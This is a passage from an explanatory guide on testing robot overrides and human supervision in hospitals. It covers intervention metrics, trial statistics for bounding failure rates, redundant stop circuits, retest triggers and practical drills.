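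Automatic warnings can also cause unnecessary interventions, and a simulation may not reveal this problem. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes software that predicts when a robot steering a device through blood vessels is about to fail. In simulation, it predicted at least 99.3% of failures. In a physical model of the vessels, its risk estimate also rose during successful runs and often crossed the 50% warning threshold, so acting on those warnings could mean withdrawing the device unnecessarily.

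People's corrections don't always improve on what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control corrected simulated robots. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Measuring the harm properly requires running the same task with and without the intervention, which is practical only in simulation. *Body and Soul*, the study in which one AI model supervised another, did this for 200 household scenes. The robot completed 115 of them alone. With the supervisor it completed 37 of the 85 it had failed, and failed 11 of the 115 it had completed. Supervision helps overall when

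failures × share rescued > successes × share spoiled

The supervisor rescues 37 of the 85 scenes that the robot fails alone (43.5%) and spoils 11 of the 115 that it completes alone (9.6%). If the robot improved until it completed 190 of the 200 scenes alone, and the supervisor's two rates stayed the same, the supervisor would rescue about 4 scenes and spoil about 18. The same supervisor can therefore go from improving the results to worsening them as the robot improves, so the hospital has to keep measuring the supervisor's net effect.

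Some of the 37 apparent rescues were luck. In ten of them the supervisor changed nothing, and a comparison run without any supervising model succeeded in nine of those ten. The sum also counts every success and failure equally, which is acceptable for dressing kits but not when one of the failures crushes someone's hand.

### Why a low intervention count proves little

Suppliers like to report how seldom people step in. The table compares three hypothetical wards over 1,000 deliveries each.

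| Ward | Needed interventions | Made when needed | Made needlessly | Total in the log | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good robot, attentive staff | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Poor robot, inattentive staff | 40 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 35 |
| Poor robot, attentive staff | 40 | 38 | 12 | 50 | 2 |

A manager who read only the log totals would rate the top two wards equally and send an inspector to the third, although the second is by far the most dangerous.

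One remedy is to compare the number of human takeovers with the robot's own failure rate. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of robots learning on the job, supervised robots completed 98% of 1,009 training episodes even though their own success rates started low, because an operator took over when they failed. The completion rate therefore measures the robot and operator together and is a poor measure of the robot alone. Two training methods needed a similar share of human control, but dividing that share by each robot's failure rate revealed a difference between them on one task, threading a nut.

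Another remedy is to record some interventions automatically. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes runs, typically an hour long, in which an intervention is counted whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator aborts. Timeouts are therefore recorded even if the supervisor isn't paying attention. But a robot that finishes on time while pressing on someone's arm won't trigger a timeout, so drills are still necessary.

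### A published evaluation

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris et al., 2026) tested whether a robot can learn when to call its supervisor. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. When the robot got stuck, they could set a waypoint to free it. They also had to check objects it had identified, so they couldn't watch it all the time. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules raised an alert when the robot stopped moving or stopped covering new ground. In the third, a learned model raised an alert when it predicted that help would be useful. The order of the sessions was random.

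| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by a useful intervention | – | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Recovery time after an alert (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The difference in recovery time wasn't statistically significant, but the gain in area and the lower workload are good evidence that better-timed alerts help a busy supervisor.

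The share of useful interventions is harder to interpret. An alert counted as successful if someone intervened and the robot then made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The average gap between alerts was about 35 seconds with 17 alerts in ten minutes and about 56 seconds with 10.7, so in the learned condition the robot had more time to make progress after an intervention. The measure also leaves out moments when the robot needed help but raised no alert.

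The robot might have recovered by itself in some cases. To test this, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in a separate simulation, with and without a simulated person's help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help. A hospital could use the same method, but it would have to score injuries and near misses, which the area explored doesn't measure.

### How many trials are enough?

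If an override fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
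| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Testers who repair the fault can't delete that trial and keep the other 299, because the repair has changed the system being tested.

Drills with staff can't show that an override fails only 1 time in 10,000. A ward that runs one drill a week has about 50 results after a year, and even if every drill succeeds, the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 6%. For a rare but deadly hazard, the hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on someone reacting.

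### When trials aren't independent

Testers can learn much less from repeated trials of a learned planner than the number of trials suggests. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI-run robots notice and fix their own failures, reran failed cases with a fresh copy of the AI agent. Two runs of the same case had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs for the model Opus 5.5 and in 52 of 72 for Sonnet 5.5. A planner that clears one bedside table ten times may therefore still fail at a different table.

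Suppose a supplier tests 30 scenes ten times each and all 300 trials succeed. If each scene always gives the same result, the 300 trials count as only 30, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5% instead of 1%. Trials can also be linked because they share a setup or an operator, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that counts a run of 1,000 control steps as a single trial. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) counts the number of objects rather than the number of attempts.

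Testers should vary the bed, the lighting, the patient's position and the staff, and report how many different scenes they used. They should also look for difficult scenes, which reveal faults faster. But the failure rate in those scenes isn't the failure rate on the ward, so testers should total the two sets of results separately.

### What design evidence adds

Pressing the stop button 30,000 times, at two minutes per press including the restart, would take almost 42 days of continuous work. A shorter test is possible because the button has two circuits, either of which can stop the robot.

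Ordinary presses don't reveal that one circuit has failed, because the other still works. Testers should disable each in turn and test the one that remains. If each circuit passes 300 presses, each plausibly fails less than 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together in fewer than

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

This takes 600 presses instead of 30,000. The confidence falls to about 90%, because both limits have to hold.

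Testing alone can't establish that the failures are independent. The evidence comes from design features such as separate contacts and separate cables, and from an analysis of what could disable both circuits at once, such as spilled water. If 5% of one circuit's failures also disabled the other, the rate of shared failures alone could reach 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. Both circuits also rely on the same brakes, which need their own tests. Component data and self-tests supply the rest of the evidence, as they do for a performance level.

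A planner offers no comparable shortcut, since nobody can divide it into two simple parts and show that they fail separately.

### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Conflicting commands, faults and drills with planted hazards; a brief check of the stop path |
| New tool or heavier load | Stopping distance, and power cuts while the robot is holding something |
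| New site | All five tests, since floors, network coverage and button positions differ |
| More robots per operator | Drills at the new ratio |
| New type of user | Drills with those users |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds recalibrated sensors, changed networks and newly discovered hazards to the list of triggers for retesting. It also says that a better average benchmark score isn't enough reason to install an update. A short retest can miss a real decline. According to *Physical AI*, testers need about 356 independent trials of each version to reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from a 60% one. A hospital that can't run that many trials should ask the supplier for its results and install the update on one robot first.

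A second robot of the same model needs its own check. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment for each robot application, even when the equipment is identical, because one robot may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway.

New users matter in testing because experience changes when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch the same recordings of a simulated robot getting stuck in tunnels. Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, who gave the robot more time to recover. Only five participants were experienced, but a hospital that tested its override on experts should still expect more needless stops from newcomers. If it tested on newcomers, it should check that they don't start waiting too long as they gain experience.

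### Signs of an override that exists only on paper

The simplest sign that an override won't work is a button that the person at risk can't reach. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), a participant who tried an eye-controlled robot arm said the emergency stop was poorly positioned. Testers on a ward should lie in the bed and try to press the button, with one arm strapped down if patients there often have a drip.

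Punishment for pressing the button is harder to spot, because it may be only a sigh from a colleague. The volunteer in *Somatic Safety* said "sorry" after stopping the robot and had worried about interrupting someone who was enjoying the session, though nobody had threatened her. The pressure is stronger on a busy ward, and OSHA lists the rush to resume work as a hazard. If one shift stops the robot far less often than another doing the same work, managers should find out why before praising that shift.

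An operator may also have a working button but be unable to see the hazard. During a drill, testers can place the mannequin's hand where the robot's arm hides it from the camera and see whether the operator stops the robot or answers "can't tell". If she lets the arm continue, the hospital should move the camera or require a nurse at the bedside.

Finally, the people on duty may never have practised using the override. Training records show who attended a course, but it may have been a year ago and on a different robot. A manager can learn more by asking each member of the night shift when they last stopped this robot, and then asking them to stop it.
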